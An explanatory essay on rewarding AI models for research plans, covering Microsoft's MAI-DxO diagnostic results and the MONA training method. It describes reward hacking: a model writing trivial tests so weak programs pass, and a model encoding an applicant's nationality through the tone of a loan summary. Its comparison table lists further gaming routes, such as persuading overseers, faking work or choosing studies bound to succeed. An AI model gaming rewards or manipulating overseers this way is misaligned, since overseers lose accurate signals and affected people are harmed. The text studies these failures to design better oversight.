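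In October 2026, Microsoft published newer results in *Science*. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases and 80% of a separate set of emergency cases (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). General physicians who could look things up correctly diagnosed 36% of the complex cases (the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统*, 2026). The study did not test specialists, who would normally see such patients. It was also a simulation, so it couldn't show whether using the system would improve patients' outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

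MAI-DxO shows that scoring the final answer need not discourage investigation if the system can investigate before it answers. It doesn't show what training on this score would do, because its panel is created by prompting existing models. A developer could use the score as a reward, but a system that listed excellent tests and never gave a diagnosis would be marked wrong.

The simulation also depends on a case file that includes the answer. A language model can generate plausible blood test results because the file names the patient's disease. To generate exam results for the tutor trial, it would have to guess whether tutors do harm, and the reward would then depend on that guess.

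### Rewarding a forecast of the plan's value

A developer who can't wait for results could pay for an expert's forecast of them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a training method around such forecasts. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the action that maximises

reward now + expected later rewards

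MONA replaces the last part, so training encourages the action that maximises

reward now + overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be

The optimisation is myopic because later rewards don't affect how the model learns to take the current step. The overseer, who can be a person or another model, considers the longer-term consequences instead.

MONA is meant to stop a model from setting up an easy reward for itself. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the model got no extra reward for writing tests that made the second step easier. Its measured reward was lower, but it wrote better programs.

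An expert could estimate today whether the tutor trial in the research plan would give a clear answer, and the model could learn from that estimate without waiting two years. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that forecasts could come from prediction markets or even whole research projects when the extra effort is worthwhile.

But an overseer who undervalues plans will give them low forecasts, so MONA will train the model to avoid them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the model still has an incentive to persuade the overseer, and that their method can't fix sycophancy. They also note that letting the model explain its action before the overseer scores it may make this kind of gaming more likely.

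The method also limits a model to ideas that the overseer can appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would struggle to produce such a move. With MONA, the search for a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture might have failed for the same reason.

Basing approval on real results can undo the protection. In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan. When the researchers based the overseer's approval on the later decision, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. Liang and colleagues, however, found that their shopping chatbot became more honest when raters saw the outcome before rating it. The two findings are compatible, because seeing the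 outcome can correct a rater who believes false reassurance, while basing approval on it can reward a model for influencing it in ways that nobody notices.

The model has less opportunity for this when independent researchers carry out its plan. The chatbot that designs the tutor trial doesn't teach the pupils or mark their exams. It could still choose a test likely to give a clear but uninformative result, such as one so easy that every pupil gets full marks.

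### Choosing between the rewards

| What earns the reward | Main cost | Delay | How a model could game it | Use on an open problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sound step | Expert labels | Little | Write steps that only look sound | Can penalize a fatal flaw in a plan |
| Right answers with honest confidence | Finding the true answer | Until the answer is known | Give a vague conclusion that is almost certainly right | Improves the probability in a combined answer but ignores the plan |
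| Results of carrying out the plan | Labour, computing or tests | An hour for a Faraday task, years for the tutor trial | Fake the work, or choose a study that is bound to succeed | Best where an agent can do the work quickly |
| An overseer's forecast | Expert time | Little | Persuade the overseer | Works at once but repeats the overseer's bias |

The best thing to reward depends mainly on how quickly someone can carry out the plan. For a question about software or machine learning, an agent may be able to run the experiment during training, so a developer can reward the result. For the tutor question, the practical choices are expert labels for the steps and a forecast of the trial's value.

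A developer could make those forecasts more trustworthy by checking the forecasters' accuracy. Experts could read the plans for some of the many education trials under way at any time and state the probability that each will give a clear answer. The developer could calculate their Brier scores when the results arrive, then have the most accurate experts score the model's plans. This would identify forecasters who give low probabilities to trials that succeed. It would not show how accurately they judge plans that no funder would support, because those trials never produce a result.
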